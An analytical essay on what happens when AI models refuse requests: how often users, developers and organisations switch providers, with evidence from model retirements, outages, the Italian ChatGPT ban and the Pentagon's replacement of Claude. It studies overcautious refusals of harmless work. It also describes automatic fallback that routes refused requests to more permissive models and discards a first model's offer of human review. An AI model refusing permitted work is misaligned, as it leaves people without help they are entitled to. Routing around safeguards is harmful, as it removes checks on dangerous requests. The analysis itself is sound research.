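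But a refusal, unlike a price rise, gives users a reason to change groups, since they are looking for a model with different rules. We can't tell from Lisk's estimate how many would do so. The estimate also depends on his assumption that the outside option is half of the market. If it is 60%, the ratio rises from 15 to about 52, and if it is two-thirds, his model breaks down. The finding that customers mostly stay within a group is more reliable than the exact ratio.

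The division also changes over time. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimates that the proprietary models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in one week of January 2026 and 23% in one week of July. Use of these models nearly tripled over those six months, but use of all other models grew much faster, so the drop in share doesn't mean that most of their customers left. Some customers did switch completely. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all of its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

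Taboga cites an earlier study of OpenRouter in which closed models cost about eight times as much per token as open ones ($1.86 per million against $0.23) and still handled about 80% of the traffic. He infers that customers pay more to avoid the trouble of moving, as well as for reliability and integration. Avoiding that trouble is probably a smaller reason on OpenRouter, where changing models can be as simple as changing a name in a program. If customers are paying for something they value in the closed models, such as better work or more trust in the company, they lose it when they turn to an open model.

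### When a provider retires a model

The work involved in a full move is easier to see in software, because programmers keep a record of every change. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub, where programmers store and share code, for changes that moved applications away from models that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had retired. A retired model stops responding, so an application that depends on it must change or fail.

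About 2,200 of these changes named the new model. Only 8% switched to another provider, and another 16% added a second provider alongside the first. Around 70% stayed with the company that had retired the old model, usually by moving to the successor it recommended. Programmers who mentioned a broken application were no more likely to switch provider than those who did not.

The amount of new code depended on how the application used the model:

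| Type of application | Share of changes | Files changed (median) | Lines added (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts only | 78% | 2 | 6 |
| Runs agents or tools | 13% | 5 | 63 |
| Retrieves documents for the model | 8% | 7 | 155 |
| Uses a fine-tuned model | 2% | 14 | 693 |

A developer who has fine-tuned a model, meaning trained it further on their own examples, has to repeat that training on the new model and change the software around it. The figure of 693 lines comes from only 62 projects. In a smaller sample that two researchers checked by hand, the median was 7 lines for prompt-only applications and between 224 and 411 for the other three types. The exact numbers are therefore uncertain, but the gap between simple and complex applications is large in both samples.

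Lines of code are also a poor measure of effort. An AI coding assistant was listed as a co-author of 43% of the changes, so a person may have typed very little. Testing could take longer than writing, but fewer than 5% of the messages mentioned a set of tests. Many of these projects apparently changed the model's name without testing the result, which a bank or hospital could not do.

The 8% figure is probably too low for detours, because a customer who still wants a refused task done has more reason to try a rival than one whose model has been retired. A company that retires a model names a successor that usually works with the same account and much of the same code. But if a model refuses a task on policy grounds, the company's other models may well refuse it too, although an older version sometimes accepts.

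The rate at which developers switch providers after a model is retired is probably higher than the rate after a refusal. Retirement stops everything the application does with that model, so the developer has to change something anyway and can compare providers at the same time. A refusal leaves most of the application working. Developers also know when a retirement is coming, with 60 days to a year of notice for most of the models in the study. A refusal can arrive without warning and may not happen again on the next attempt.

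Kim's figures also omit projects that their owners abandoned when the model stopped working, since these would leave no record of a move. The 8% is therefore a share of those who found a replacement, and calculating a diversion ratio would also require knowing how many gave up.

The 16% who added a second provider may be the most relevant group for refusals. They kept the first provider and can send a task to the second when the first refuses it.

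### Moving a long conversation

A model may refuse a request after hours of work, when the conversation already contains documents, decisions and drafts. To continue with another model, the user has to send it that history.

Chat models do not store earlier messages, so the software resends the whole conversation with every new message. Providers often keep a processed copy of the earlier text, called a cache, and charge much less for text already in it. A new provider has no such copy, so it charges the full price for the earlier text.

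*Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares the charges for sending the same history to a DeepSeek model that had already cached it and to one of Alibaba's Qwen models, which had not. The comparison covered three history lengths, with twenty trials at each. The extra charge for switching ranged from 1,225% to 2,529% of DeepSeek's cached charge.

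These percentages are large because the cached charge is tiny. DeepSeek's listed price for new input at peak times was 2 yuan per million tokens, and its price for cached input was 0.04 yuan, one-fiftieth as much. Qwen charged 0.8 yuan for new input. At the study's exchange rate of 7.1 yuan to the dollar, the approximate sums were:

| Length of history | Continue with DeepSeek | Switch to Qwen | Extra cost | Premium |
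|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 0.01 cents | 0.15 cents | 0.14 cents | 1,225% |
| 100,000 tokens | 0.06 cents | 1.6 cents | 1.5 cents | 2,412% |
| 200,000 tokens | 0.12 cents | 3.1 cents | 3.0 cents | 2,529% |

Moving a history of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, cost one and a half cents. Lu and colleagues also found that sending this history to Qwen cost 44% less than sending it to DeepSeek would have without caching. The premium for switching therefore comes from losing DeepSeek's caching discount, which a user who returned to DeepSeek after the cache had expired would also have lost.

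Both of these models are cheap, and frontier models cost more. Taboga lists July 2026 prices of $10 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5, $5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $3 for Kimi K3. At those prices, sending a 100,000-token history, about the length of a novel, would cost $1.00, $0.50 or $0.30. The user would pay this only once if the new provider then caches the text. The cost can be somewhat higher because models divide text into tokens differently. In the experiment, Qwen split the same text into 34% to 40% more tokens than DeepSeek did.

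The cost matters more for software that makes many detours. If an application sent 1,000 refused requests a day to GPT-5.6 Sol, each with a different 100,000-token history, the histories alone would cost $500 a day. Sending a 2,000-token summary of each history instead would cost $10 a day. Most detours need only the request and some background, so a summary will often be enough.

Switching models mid-conversation can also affect the quality of the work. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had one model take over another's conversation for a single turn. On a test of following instructions over several turns, the effect on the success rate ranged from a loss of 8 percentage points to a gain of 13. Some models did worse when continuing almost any other model's conversation, while others did better.

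A weaker model may benefit from work a stronger one has already done. In *The Handoff Tax* (2026), a cheap GPT model scored 85 on coding tasks by itself and 90 to 96 when it took over partway through from a more expensive one. On another set of tasks, it scored 73 by itself and no better after taking over. How well a substitute compares with the original model can therefore depend on when the original refuses. A user who gets poor results from a takeover can give the second model a clean summary and let it start again.

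### Casual users

People who use a chatbot's app pay nothing or a monthly subscription, so token prices hardly affect them. A rival's app lacks everything their usual app has stored about them, such as their preferences, projects and past conversations. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026) notes that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each keep this memory within their own service, with no common format.

Companies competing for each other's users have made it easier to switch. Google's *Make the switch* (2026) announces tools for importing memories and chat history from other AI apps into Gemini, available to all consumer accounts. Tom's Guide's *You can move your ChatGPT memory to Claude in 60 seconds* describes a similar feature in Claude. The user copies what the old chatbot has stored about them and pastes it into Claude, which takes less than a minute.

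These tools copy memories to the new service and do not require the user to close the old account. Someone could import their memories into Gemini once and then use it only when ChatGPT refuses something. Tools that companies built to encourage switching therefore also make it easier to use a second service only for refused requests. The user does lose some privacy, since a second company now holds the same personal details.

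Tom's Guide's *Google just fixed the biggest problem with leaving ChatGPT* reports that the "QuitChatGPT" movement led many people to switch chatbots and that Claude reached the top of Apple's app store. This suggests consumers will move in large numbers when they want to. But the app store ranking doesn't measure how many left ChatGPT for good, because a person can download Claude and keep using ChatGPT.

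Imported memory may work less well than the original. *Memory Canonicalization* discusses an earlier study in which agents performed worse when they simply shared memories with agents built on a different model. This matters more to someone who has talked through a divorce with one chatbot for months than to someone who wants a letter written, because the letter needs only the request and a few lines of background.

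For a casual user, taking a single refused request to another provider takes a few minutes and is usually free. Switching providers entirely might take an hour of copying, sorting and getting used to a new app. If many casual users still don't replace a refused answer, the time and money involved are unlikely to be the reason. They may not know which model would accept the request, or they may not want the answer enough to look for one.

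### Developers

When a model refuses a request inside an application, the user can't switch to another model unless the developer has provided one. To provide one, the developer needs an account with a second provider, code that can call its model, and prompts that work there. They also need a way to detect refusals, which is harder than detecting failed requests because a refusal arrives as an ordinary answer.

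Some developers use a gateway, which is software that lets an application call many providers' models in the same way. Only about 3% of the changes that Kim studied were in applications that already had a gateway or something similar, and another 4% added one. The changes that added one had a median of 164 new lines of code, which is the nearest available estimate of the work needed to let an application send refused tasks to another provider. That count includes the code for replacing the retired model, so the gateway alone may take fewer lines.

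Gateways do not remove every difference between providers. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) used one to send requests to GPT-5.1 from an application that extracted information from technical datasheets. One version of the application sent each datasheet as a PDF, which the gateway translated into a form that the new service rejected every time. Another version finished and passed its accuracy check, but the gateway had silently discarded the model's record of its reasoning. Both versions worked properly with the provider's own format.

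The first of these failures is easy to notice and fix. The second produces no error message, so it could go on for months in an application that has to keep such records. A developer who wants a dependable substitute therefore has to test it before the original model refuses a task.

A full migration also has to deal with the application's stored data. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) advises developers to test the new model on the old memories, rebuild the indexes used to search them, and keep the original records where policy allows. A detour avoids most of this work because the memories stay where they are and the application sends the second model only what it needs.

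Large commercial applications have practice at changing models. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million chats a month in six regions of the world. Its developers have to replace a retired model about once a year without lowering quality, slowing the service or greatly raising costs. They built a standard procedure for comparing candidates. A company with such a procedure could also use it to choose a second provider for requests that its main model refuses.

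A developer's main cost in adding a second provider is fixed, so the cost per rerouted request falls as refusals become more common. Suppose adding and testing the provider takes one eight-hour day at $100 an hour. Over a year, that $800 comes to 8 cents per refused request for an application that gets 10,000 refusals, and $40 for one that gets 20. The first developer will probably add the provider, and may well automate the switch, while the second will probably leave the user to find another model. For developers, refusals should therefore still have the most effect in small applications and on rare kinds of request.

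### Organisations

An organisation can have the money and skill to use another model and still lack permission. Costa (2026), in *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*, explains that each added AI company needs its own security review and an agreement on how it may process, keep and use the organisation's data. Staff also have to check the new supplier's documents against the relevant regulations. Taboga adds that banks, hospitals, law firms and public bodies need a supplier they can hold liable. A downloaded model comes with no such supplier, which may be one reason open models threaten the leading companies less than their test scores suggest.

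Most very large companies have already done this work more than once. In a January 2026 survey of 100 executives at the world's largest companies, 81% said their company was using or testing three or more model families. A separate survey found that only 11% of business teams had changed provider in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. Costa concludes that big organisations add providers and rarely replace them.

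Andreessen Horowitz, which ran the first survey, has a stake in OpenAI, and Menlo Ventures, which ran the second, has a stake in Anthropic. Costa notes this and compares their results with payment records and other data. The 81% figure may still be consistent with the finding that over half of Azure's customers used a single model, because the survey covered only huge companies, included models they were merely testing, and counted models from every supplier. A company can also have contracts with three providers and send nearly all of its work to one.

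Switching is easy for a company that already uses models from several providers. JPMorgan, an American bank, built a portal for over 200,000 employees that works with models from different companies, because the bank did not want "to be beholden to any one model provider". If one model refuses a legitimate task there, moving the task to another approved model should need no new contract. Morgan Stanley, another bank, chose to work closely with OpenAI alone. If OpenAI's models refused a task, the bank would find it harder to use another model, at least until it had approved a second supplier.

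Governments can also arrange access in advance. In August 2025 the US General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, signed agreements for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within fifteen days. ChatGPT and Claude cost $1 each per agency and Gemini cost $0.47, and an agency could adopt any or all of them. Replacing a model that is already part of a military system takes much more work, as the Pentagon found in 2026.

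A smaller organisation, such as the housing office, may have only one approved supplier. If it buys its models through a cloud platform such as Azure, which sells models from several developers, it may be able to use a rival's model through the same account. Otherwise the office would have to approve a new company to receive tenants' names, addresses and repair reports, some of which mention illness or disability. It might do that for a job it needs every week, but would be unlikely to for a single refused letter.

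An approved-supplier list limits what an organisation does officially, but its employees may ignore it. Costa cites a 2025 IBM study in which only 17% of organisations had technical controls to stop employees from uploading confidential data to public AI tools. One company found that its employees were spending $120,000 a year on AI with their own cards, and none of this appeared in any provider's records. A clerk whose approved model refuses a task can paste it into a personal chatbot account in a minute, as easily as any other casual user.

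How hard it is for an organisation to switch providers therefore depends mostly on which ones it has already approved and how well it enforces its rules. If it has approved a second provider, the need to switch should barely reduce the replacement share. If it has approved only one and has strict controls, a refused task may have to wait until another provider is approved, and small or occasional tasks may never justify that effort. If it has approved only one and has weak controls, its records may suggest that the task was not done when an employee has already done it on another model.

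## How much do delay and extra steps reduce use?

Some people will not switch to another model after a refusal, even if switching takes only a minute. It is hard to estimate how many from chat logs, because the logs end when the user leaves. Better evidence comes from cases where people lost access to a whole service because of a government ban, a technical failure or an experiment.

Losing a service differs from being refused in two ways. A service that has gone down will probably come back, so its users can wait, but waiting doesn't resolve a refusal. An outage also stops all of a user's work at once, which gives them more reason to set up an alternative than a single refused request would. These differences have opposite effects on whether users switch, so the figures below are a rough guide to how people respond to obstacles, not estimates for refusals.

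### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, then four months old, over privacy concerns. Italians regained access about four weeks later. Because the ban was sudden and applied to one country, economists could use public GitHub records to compare the work of Italian programmers with that of programmers elsewhere in Europe.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), an early analysis of the ban, suggested that for two working days it halved the likelihood that an Italian developer would publish a finished version of some software on a given day. The likelihood fell by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4%, and only among users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. Broader measures of the same users' output showed no clear change, so the result does not mean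 that their output as a whole halved. The effect on finished versions disappeared over the next three working days.

A year later the same economists replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They compared over 36,000 users across the first four working days of the ban and found no clear change in overall output. But Italian users became about a third less likely to close an "issue", GitHub's term for a bug report or an item on a project's to-do list. Less experienced developers became slightly more productive. The economists think this is because ChatGPT in 2023 often gave beginners faulty code, which they struggled to recognise and repair.

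Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed about 88,000 developers in Italy, France and Portugal through the entire ban and reached a different conclusion in *Beyond Code*. Italian output fell by 6.4%. It fell by 15.2% among the newest quarter of users and had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended. More experienced users showed no clear change.

The two teams therefore disagree about whether beginners gained or lost. They defined beginners differently and chose different comparison countries. Kreitmeir and Raschky also measured whether a developer produced anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues measured how much each one produced. The four-week period is more useful for studying replacement because it gives people time to find a substitute. The loss was statistically clear in the first and fourth weeks but not in between, rather than fading steadily as one would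 expect if more and more people were finding substitutes.

It is also unclear what Italians could have switched to. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Google's Bard remained accessible. Bonabi and colleagues reply that neither had launched in Europe yet, and they are more convincing because they give launch dates of July 2023 for Bard and May 2024 for Claude. Programmers could still pay for GitHub Copilot, a coding tool that runs on OpenAI's technology. Output fell by 5.2% in projects written in languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% in projects written in other languages. If some programmers switched to Copilot, output would fall less in the languages it supports, but a difference this small could easily be chance.

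Many Italians looked for a way round the ban instead. On the first working day, searches about VPNs, which make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale, then fell back over the next three days. Use of one hard-to-block route into Tor, a network that hides where its users are, rose by about 9% that week. Bonabi and colleagues think VPNs made little difference. They assume few people had one in the first week, and their results for that week resemble those for the whole month. But the surge in searches on the first working day makes that assumption doubtful.

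The 6.4% fall, if correct, is a share of all output, most of which never depended on ChatGPT, so it doesn't measure the remaining effect. Suppose 8% of output would have vanished without any substitute. A 6.4% fall would then mean that Italians replaced only a fifth of what they lost. If 16% would have vanished, they replaced three-fifths. Neither team could measure how much would have vanished. If one chatbot were banned today, people would have many more rivals to choose from, but they also have much more work that depends on a chatbot.

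### What happens during an AI outage

More recent outages happened when rivals were easy to find. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, collected records of 5,868 incidents at 30 AI providers in 2025 and 2026 and compared them with activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Traders there use automated programs, and the blockchain publicly records when traders publish new programs and when existing ones trade.

On the day of an eight-hour AI disruption, the number of traders publishing a new program fell to 67% of its usual level. Two days later it was 66%, and on the third day it rebounded. Programs that were already running kept trading because they do not use a language model before each trade. Wu explains the pattern by noting that a program takes days to write and test, so stopping work on Monday can reduce releases on Wednesday. The rebound suggests that the outages postponed much of this work rather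 than preventing it.

In the hours when OpenAI's services were down, traders created new programs at 68% of the usual rate. The fall is surprisingly large, because on most of these occasions they could presumably have used Claude or Gemini. Many traders seem to have waited, but this is an inference from the drop in new programs, since the blockchain does not record which AI service a trader uses or whether they switched.

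Delay matters far more to some users than to others. A trading program that will be useful for a month loses about 7% of its useful life if it arrives two days late, while an investor reacting to company news may have only a few hours. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* that stock trading volume dropped significantly during ChatGPT outages, and dropped more for companies with news just before or during the outage. Investors trading on that news had the strongest reason to switch to another chatbot at once, but evidently many did not, or did not manage it in time.

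Nobody seems to have measured how many users switch from one AI service to another during an outage. The closest evidence is search traffic. According to IBTimes UK's *While ChatGPT Falters, Claude and Gemini Gather Steam*, "ChatGPT Down" became the second most-searched term in the United States during an outage of more than ten hours, and searches for alternatives surged. But people who searched for alternatives may have either opened an account elsewhere or waited for ChatGPT to return.

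A second provider helps only if it is working when the first one is not. On the morning of 3 September 2026, Claude and Grok started to fail within minutes of each other, and ChatGPT followed about an hour later. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, compared the companies' incident records and found that all three were affected at once for 93 minutes. Some Gemini users also reported trouble. No company has linked the failures to a common cause. During those 93 minutes, a customer with access to all three was no better off than one with access to only one of them. Access to several models likewise doesn't help when they all refuse the same request.

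### Where the lost minutes went

The best measurements of where people go come from a different kind of service. On 4 October 2021, a faulty maintenance command took Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp offline worldwide for about six hours. Valet (2026), in *User Behavior in Digital Markets*, reports a study with Dominik Rehse that used tracking software on the devices of 11,864 Americans and 2,420 Spaniards. All of them used at least one service owned by Meta, the company behind the three apps. The study estimates how people's use of other services changed for each minute they lost, which makes it a version of the diversion ratio in units of time. For every hour lost on Meta's services, the changes were:

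| Change in use, in minutes | United States | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Rival social media | +4 | +7 |
| Rival messaging services | +4 | +7 |
| All services not owned by Meta | −19 | +38 |
| Total time on the device | −79 | −22 |

Spaniards moved about 38 minutes of each lost hour to other activities on their devices and spent the other 22 minutes away from them. Americans also used their devices less for everything else, perhaps because notifications from Facebook and Instagram prompt many of them to pick up their phones. In both countries, far more of the lost time went to the outside option than to the closest rivals.

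People switched much more if they had already used a rival. Americans who had used another messaging service in the previous four weeks spent almost 6 minutes of each lost hour on such services. Those who had not used one spent about 4 seconds. In Spain the figures were 13 minutes and 2 minutes. Very few of the people without another messaging app installed one, though they could all have done so in a couple of minutes.

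Switching also took time to begin. During the first three hours, Americans spent less time than usual on the most popular services outside Meta. During the next three, they spent 25 minutes of each lost hour on those services. They may have expected Facebook to return at any moment, or needed time to find something else to do. Either way, people will switch less during an outage that ends within an hour or two than during one that lasts all day.

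Some of the change seems to have lasted. In the United States, the third of users who had relied on Meta most cut its share of their device time by 2.6 percentage points more than the lightest third did over the following four weeks. In Spain, the difference was 2.9 points. The difference grew every week. Part of it may be a statistical artefact, because people selected for unusually heavy use in one month tend to be closer to the average in the next. If the rest is real, six hours without a service changed some people's habits.

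A chatbot should be easier to replace than WhatsApp, because a messaging app is useless without one's friends on it and a chatbot isn't. People also use social media to pass the time, which they can do in other ways, whereas someone with a report due on Friday still has to write it. For both reasons, the share of lost AI work that goes to rivals is probably higher than these figures. The gap between people who have already tried a rival and people who haven't seems more likely than the figures themselves to hold for chatbots.

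### Four days without any language model

Diaries can cover what people do away from their devices, which tracking software misses. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users of language models in South Korea to give them up for four working days and keep a diary. Most were students, and the others included a junior developer, a DJ and a private English tutor. Because every language model was off limits, the study shows only what people do without one, not whether they would switch to a rival model.

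Some participants put tasks off until the study was over. One gave up organising information, which she would normally have left to a model. A graduate student who always had ChatGPT revise her English emails to her professor decided that they didn't have to be perfect and sent them unrevised. Preparing materials took the tutor much longer than she had expected, so she had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime.

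Market data would record all of these people as taking the outside option, but their losses differed widely. The unrevised email probably worked nearly as well as a polished one would have. The postponed tasks lost only the value of being done four days sooner, and the tutor got her materials but gave up her evenings. Only the abandoned task adds nothing to the replacement share.

Participants were reluctant to ask other people for help because they felt they would be a burden. One feared being seen as someone who bothers others with questions that are easy to look up. Another had preferred switching from ChatGPT to Grok for a second opinion over consulting a person. When the study left them no choice, two participants found human help more useful than a model's. For people like these, a colleague may be a good substitute for the model but the last one they try.

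The study probably understates how hard it is to go without a model. Participants knew the study would end after four days, so it made sense to put tasks off. One said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. The diaries may therefore be missing the tasks for which a model was hardest to replace.

### When friction stops people and when it teaches them

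Kreitmeir and Raschky cite two studies of internet censorship in China whose results appear to conflict. In one, *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) gave students free access to a tool that opened blocked websites. Few used it to read uncensored news until the researchers also encouraged them to, after which their knowledge and political beliefs changed. Free access alone was not enough because most students had no particular wish to get around the censorship.

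Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, studied a government's sudden block of Instagram. Many users responded by getting tools to reach it again, and the same tools opened other sites that the government had blocked long before. These users ended up with more access to censored material than before the Instagram block.

The Instagram users wanted back an app they had opened every day, while the students had never relied on the blocked sites and did not know what those sites offered. Once the Instagram users had a tool to reach Instagram, they could visit any other blocked site with almost no extra effort.

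The same logic applies to refusals. Let *F* be the one-time effort of setting up a second provider, *c* the effort of sending it a task, and *v* the most effort that a refused task is worth to the user. For a single refusal:

without a second provider, the user replaces the task if v > F + c

with one already set up, the user replaces the task if v > c

Suppose *F* is ten minutes and *c* is two. A user without a second provider gives up on any refused task worth only five minutes of effort. If the model then refuses a task worth fifteen minutes, the user opens an account with a rival. After that, refused five-minute tasks go to the rival too, so later refusals have less effect. A user who expected many refusals would open the account sooner, but most people encounter refusals too rarely to plan for them.

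If this is right, a company that withdraws help its users already rely on will drive more of them to substitutes than a company that never offered it. The biologists whose protein work Claude Opus 4.6 accepted and Opus 4.7 refused are like the Instagram users. They know that a model can do the task, and they may be halfway through it. Someone who asks a model for something new out of curiosity is more like the students in Chen and Yang's study, and may well give up after a refusal.

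Refusing harmless but valuable requests therefore also has a drawback that is easy to overlook. Each refusal gives an ordinary user a reason to set up a second provider, which is then available when the first refuses something for a good reason. The Meta outage is consistent with this, since people who had already used a rival did most of the switching.

Refusals are much easier to get around than state censorship, because bypassing a state firewall can carry legal risk and opening Gemini after Claude refuses carries none. Delay and extra steps mainly affect requests that users care little about, and ten minutes of effort is unlikely to deter people planning serious harm. The added effort matters more if the harm comes from many people casually handing over decisions, as in the housing example.

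### Automatic fallback

An application with automatic fallback switches models without anyone having to notice the problem, think of an alternative and act. It sends the request to its usual model and checks the reply. If the reply is an error, or nothing arrives within a set time, the application sends the request to a second model and shows the user that model's answer. This usually adds only seconds of delay.

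A filter's block may come with an error message that the application can recognise, but a model's own refusal looks like any other answer. The software therefore has to search for typical phrases or have another model judge whether the reply did the task. Both methods make mistakes. A phrase search, for example, would discard replies in which the model announces a refusal and then answers anyway. Partial answers are even harder to detect, because most of the text is real work and nothing marks the missing part. Fallback will therefore replace flat refusals more reliably than partial answers.

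The share of the refused output that fallback replaces is the product of three fractions:

share replaced = f × a × q

Here *f* is the fraction of refusals that the software detects, *a* is the fraction of those that the second model accepts, and *q* is the relative quality of its work. With invented values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.95, fallback replaces about 60% of the output before the user does anything. But *a* can be far lower for dangerous requests. GPT-5.5 accepted about 12% of protein-design tasks involving the most controlled pathogens and toxins, all of which Claude Opus 4.7 refused. With *f* and *q* unchanged, falling back from Claude to GPT-5.5 would replace only about a tenth of the output on those tasks.

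Few users will paste the same request into five chatbots, but an application can try five models in less than a minute. The number of attempts then hardly matters, and which requests get answered depends on the most permissive model on the developer's list.

We don't know how many applications automatically switch to another model after a refusal. Kim found that software layers connecting an application to several providers are rare in public code. Ticong notes that an application built around one provider can switch automatically during an outage only if its developers prepared for it, and that coding tools may stay down until engineers reroute them.

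Marketplaces make the preparation easier. Jasani's *Dinner is Served* describes OpenRouter products that choose a model for each request, so customers don't need to know how hundreds of models differ. The number of OpenRouter users who use several model families roughly doubled between January and May 2026. Jasani works for OpenRouter and mostly links the trend to cost and new uses, without mentioning refusals. But choosing a model on price can have the same result as fallback. If the software picks a cheap, permissive model at the start, the request never reaches a stricter model that might have refused it.

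In either case, the user may not know which model wrote the answer. Suppose the housing office's software uses fallback. The first model offers to draft a ranking for a person to check. The software classes this offer as a refusal, discards it, and passes the request to a second model, which sends an unreviewed list to the contractors. Nobody in the office learns of the first model's offer, so nobody considers whether it would have been better. A clerk who had to open another chatbot and explain the job again would have read the first reply. Some of the people Tang and colleagues interviewed came to agree with a refusal after thinking about it, which they could not have done if they hadn't known about it.

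### Fallback to the same company's weaker model

A provider can pass blocked requests to one of its own weaker models. Anthropic can do this with requests to its Claude Fable models, as happened with some on the Intelligence Index. The user gets an answer without going to a rival, and Anthropic withholds only the extra ability of its strongest model.

The index consists of ordinary tests, so most of the blocks were presumably false alarms. In those cases, an answer from a slightly weaker model is much better than none. If the task is routine, the user may not notice any difference. On a long and difficult task, the loss could be large, and if the product doesn't tell users about the change, they would have no way of knowing that a rival's best model might do better.

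When a request really is dangerous, the arrangement protects people only if the weaker model can't do the task or also refuses it. A company that relies on the arrangement therefore has to know what the weaker model can do, and check again whenever it replaces that model with a better one.

This kind of fallback may also slow the learning that Hobbs and Roberts described. Suppose a safeguard blocks 100 requests, of which 95 are harmless. If the company refuses them all, 95 ordinary users have a reason to open an account elsewhere. If a weaker model answers the harmless ones at 90% of the stronger model's quality, most of those users will probably stay. The five users with harmful requests can still go to a rival.

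## What happened when the Pentagon replaced Claude?

In 2026 the US military replaced Claude after Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions on how the military could use it. The two sides went to court, which left a rare public record of how a customer responds to a refusal.

### Two limits in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Both sides accept most of the facts about their dispute, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set these out in August in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

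In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users had Claude Gov, a version of the model with looser rules than commercial customers get. By January 2026 the rules allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without meaningful human supervision.

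In autumn 2025 the two sides began talks on extending Claude's use to the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put a similar term into every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two.

The dispute was about Anthropic's refusal, by contract, to allow certain uses of Claude, though the model's training might also have led it to decline some requests. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the contract's bans and couldn't see how the military used the model. Claude Gov's monitoring software scored prompts for risk but couldn't block them, and Anthropic had no access to the scores.

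The government had met a more ordinary refusal in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work, so the agency did not need another provider.

### Why neither side gave way

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If so, a promise to obey the law would not be enough.

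The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied that it wanted to do either of these things and called the idea a false narrative, according to Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools*. The Pentagon objected to a supplier deciding which lawful uses the military could make of its model. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, also worried that Claude might stop working in the middle of a mission. He recalled Anthropic saying at a December meeting that officials could get exceptions to a ban by calling the company in real time. Michael saw this as giving a company a role in approving operations.

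A reported conversation about the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, added to the distrust. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quotes a senior official who said that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir, a defence software company, whether the military had used Claude in the raid. Michael later cited what appears to be the same conversation as a reason for concern. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use of Claude in the raid.

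The government no longer disputes that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it, so the evidence does not support the fear that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation. The risk that a model's own training might make it refuse unexpectedly is harder to rule out. But that risk exists with every supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other models.

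The government's remaining argument was about trust. Its lawyer told the appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). This is a reasonable worry for a customer, and a reason to set up an alternative early.

### From the refusal to the removal order

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". He said Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. If Anthropic refused, he would name it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

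The two threats imply opposite views of how replaceable Claude was, since a government wouldn't exclude a supplier it thought it needed, or compel one to deliver if it thought it could manage without it. Amodei called the threats contradictory and refused publicly on 26 February.

The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies that needed to phase it out, such as the Pentagon, six months to do so. On 3 March Hegseth formally named Anthropic a supply-chain risk, under a law that covers suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage or spy on military systems. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days, and extended the ban to defence contracts.

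Civilian agencies moved much faster, which shows that an organisation can remove a model almost at once if it doesn't wait for a replacement. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal staffing, blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The health department announced it would disable Claude and told employees to "identify potential alternatives".

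The Pentagon kept using Claude, including in its operations against Iran, while it arranged substitutes, so the long replacement didn't mean months of lost use.

### Forecasts and the outcome

Estimates of how long the Pentagon would need to replace Claude varied widely. In late February, people familiar with the dispute told Defense One that the military could take three months or longer to regain access to such a powerful tool on its classified networks, and 12 months or more to replace the capability. In March, Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, said in a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times that certifying a replacement system for military use could take 12 to 18 months.

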